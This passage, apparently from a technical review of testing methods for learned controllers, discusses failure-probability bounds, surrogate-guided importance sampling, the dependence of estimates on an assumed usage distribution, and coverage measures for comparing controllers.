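where $\hat{V}$ is the sample variance of the weighted outcomes. (The paper's statement of the theorem puts the last term under the square root, but the proof has it outside.) The bound holds even if the surrogate is poor, because a poor surrogate increases $\hat{V}$ and so raises the bound.

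They tested it on a simulated quadrotor drone that had to stay within a range of heights. The true failure probability was about 1.37%. With a million runs and $\beta = 10^{-6}$, their bound was 1.38%, compared with 1.43% for random tests. The 1.38% is surprisingly low. With their $\alpha$ of 0.15, the formula adds about 0.02 percentage points to the estimate even if every test from the surrogate's region fails, and their region missed some of the failures. The advantage over random tests may therefore be smaller than it appears.

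Such a bound needs a great many runs. In the example with hard and easy situations, 1,000 tests split equally between the two groups typically give a 95% bound of 3.2%, of which the last term alone contributes 1.7 percentage points. With random testing, 1,000 runs would typically produce 11 failures, for a bound of 1.8%. The weighted estimate is more precise, but its bound is looser and becomes tighter than the bound from random testing only after roughly 120,000 runs, which would take about 41 days at 30 seconds per run.

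Other methods save runs by using the surrogate's predictions in place of real outcomes. After the 999 tests of the runway detector, Moss and colleagues used the surrogate to predict the outcomes of 250,000 combinations of approach angle and distance, and added up the probabilities of the combinations it classified as failures. *Proposal-Guided Greedy Surrogate Refinement for PDE-Driven High-Dimensional Rare-Event Estimation* (2026) divides the error of such an estimate into sampling error, which shrinks as the sample grows, and bias from configurations that the surrogate misclassifies, which a larger sample of predictions does not reduce. On three artificial problems with two inputs each, Moss and colleagues' estimates were within 1% of the true failure probability. A Humanoid configuration has 47 inputs, and Indago's classifier missed about half of the failures in its log, so the bias there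 could be large.

*Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (Renganathan and Booth, 2026) reduces the number of runs needed in another way, by using the same runs to train the surrogate and to decide where to sample. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of events as rare as one in a billion in the output of AI models, but its method requires altering the model's weights, which a black-box tester cannot do.

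These recent methods have not settled the question for learned controllers. The drone in Dietrich and colleagues' experiment has a hand-designed controller, as do most of the systems Delecki and colleagues tested. Nobody appears to have published a comparable bound for the Parking, Humanoid or Driving controllers.

### Which situations occur in use?

All these estimates depend on $p$, and a bound on the sampling error does not cover mistakes in $p$. In the example, if hard situations make up 4% of use instead of 2%, the failure probability is 2.1%, almost twice as high. If they make up 0.5%, it is 0.35%.

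For the runway detector, Moss and colleagues assumed that approach angles follow a bell curve with a mean of 3 degrees and a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees. They stress that the estimated failure probability depends largely on such choices, and suggest learning $p$ from recorded flights. Uesato and colleagues took their humanoid starting poses from episodes of another trained controller, so their failure rate applies only to those poses, not to a robot that had just been pushed or had stepped on something. Similarly, the Driving controller's failure rate on real roads could differ from both its rate on logged tracks and its apparently much lower rate on randomly generated ones.

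A tester can report a separate failure rate for each kind of situation, such as 50% for hard ones and 0.1% for easy ones, without settling on one $p$. Users can then apply their own mix of situations. A user who meets hard situations 10% of the time would get a failure probability of 5.1%. If records show only that hard situations make up at most 5% of use, the failure probability is at most 2.6%. The separate rates must come from random tests within each kind of situation, not from the failures that a guided search finds there.

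### What varied failures can support without a usage model

Even without $p$, a confirmed failure shows that the controller has a weakness, and a varied set of failures can reveal several. This is enough to justify more training or a restriction on use. If the Parking controller often hits a car beside the target spot, the developer can forbid it to use such spots until the problem is fixed, without knowing how often drivers choose them.

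If a guided search finds no failures in 100 tests, the tester cannot conclude that the controller will fail less than 3% of the time in use. Even if the tests were independent draws from $q$, the $3/n$ bound would apply to the mix of situations in $q$, not the mix the controller meets in use. Finding no failures is more reassuring when the tests are harder, but only if the surrogate correctly predicted which tests would be hard.

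For cases without a usable $p$, Corso and colleagues describe measures of how well the tests fill the input space. One of them lays a grid over the space, with neighbouring points a distance $\delta$ apart, and computes

$$C = 1 - \frac{1}{n\delta}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\min(d_j, \delta),$$

where $n$ is now the number of grid points and $d_j$ is the distance from point $j$ to the nearest test. On a line from 0 to 1 with grid points at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, tests at 0, 0.3 and 0.9 have distances of 0, 0.05, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.1, which gives a coverage of 60%. The tester can use this to find gaps and decide where to test next. It does not mean that the controller is safe in 60% of situations, since the untested parts could be the ones that occur most often. It is also impractical for Humanoid, because a grid over so many dimensions has far too many points.

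Comparing two controllers does not require an exact $p$ if one of them fails less often in every group of situations, but the tests must not favour either controller. If a search selected 50 configurations because controller A was likely to fail on them, controller B may do better on those 50 and still fail more often elsewhere. Running both controllers on the same random tests from each group avoids this problem. So does running a separate search against each controller and then testing both on all the configurations found, but this compares them only on hard cases.
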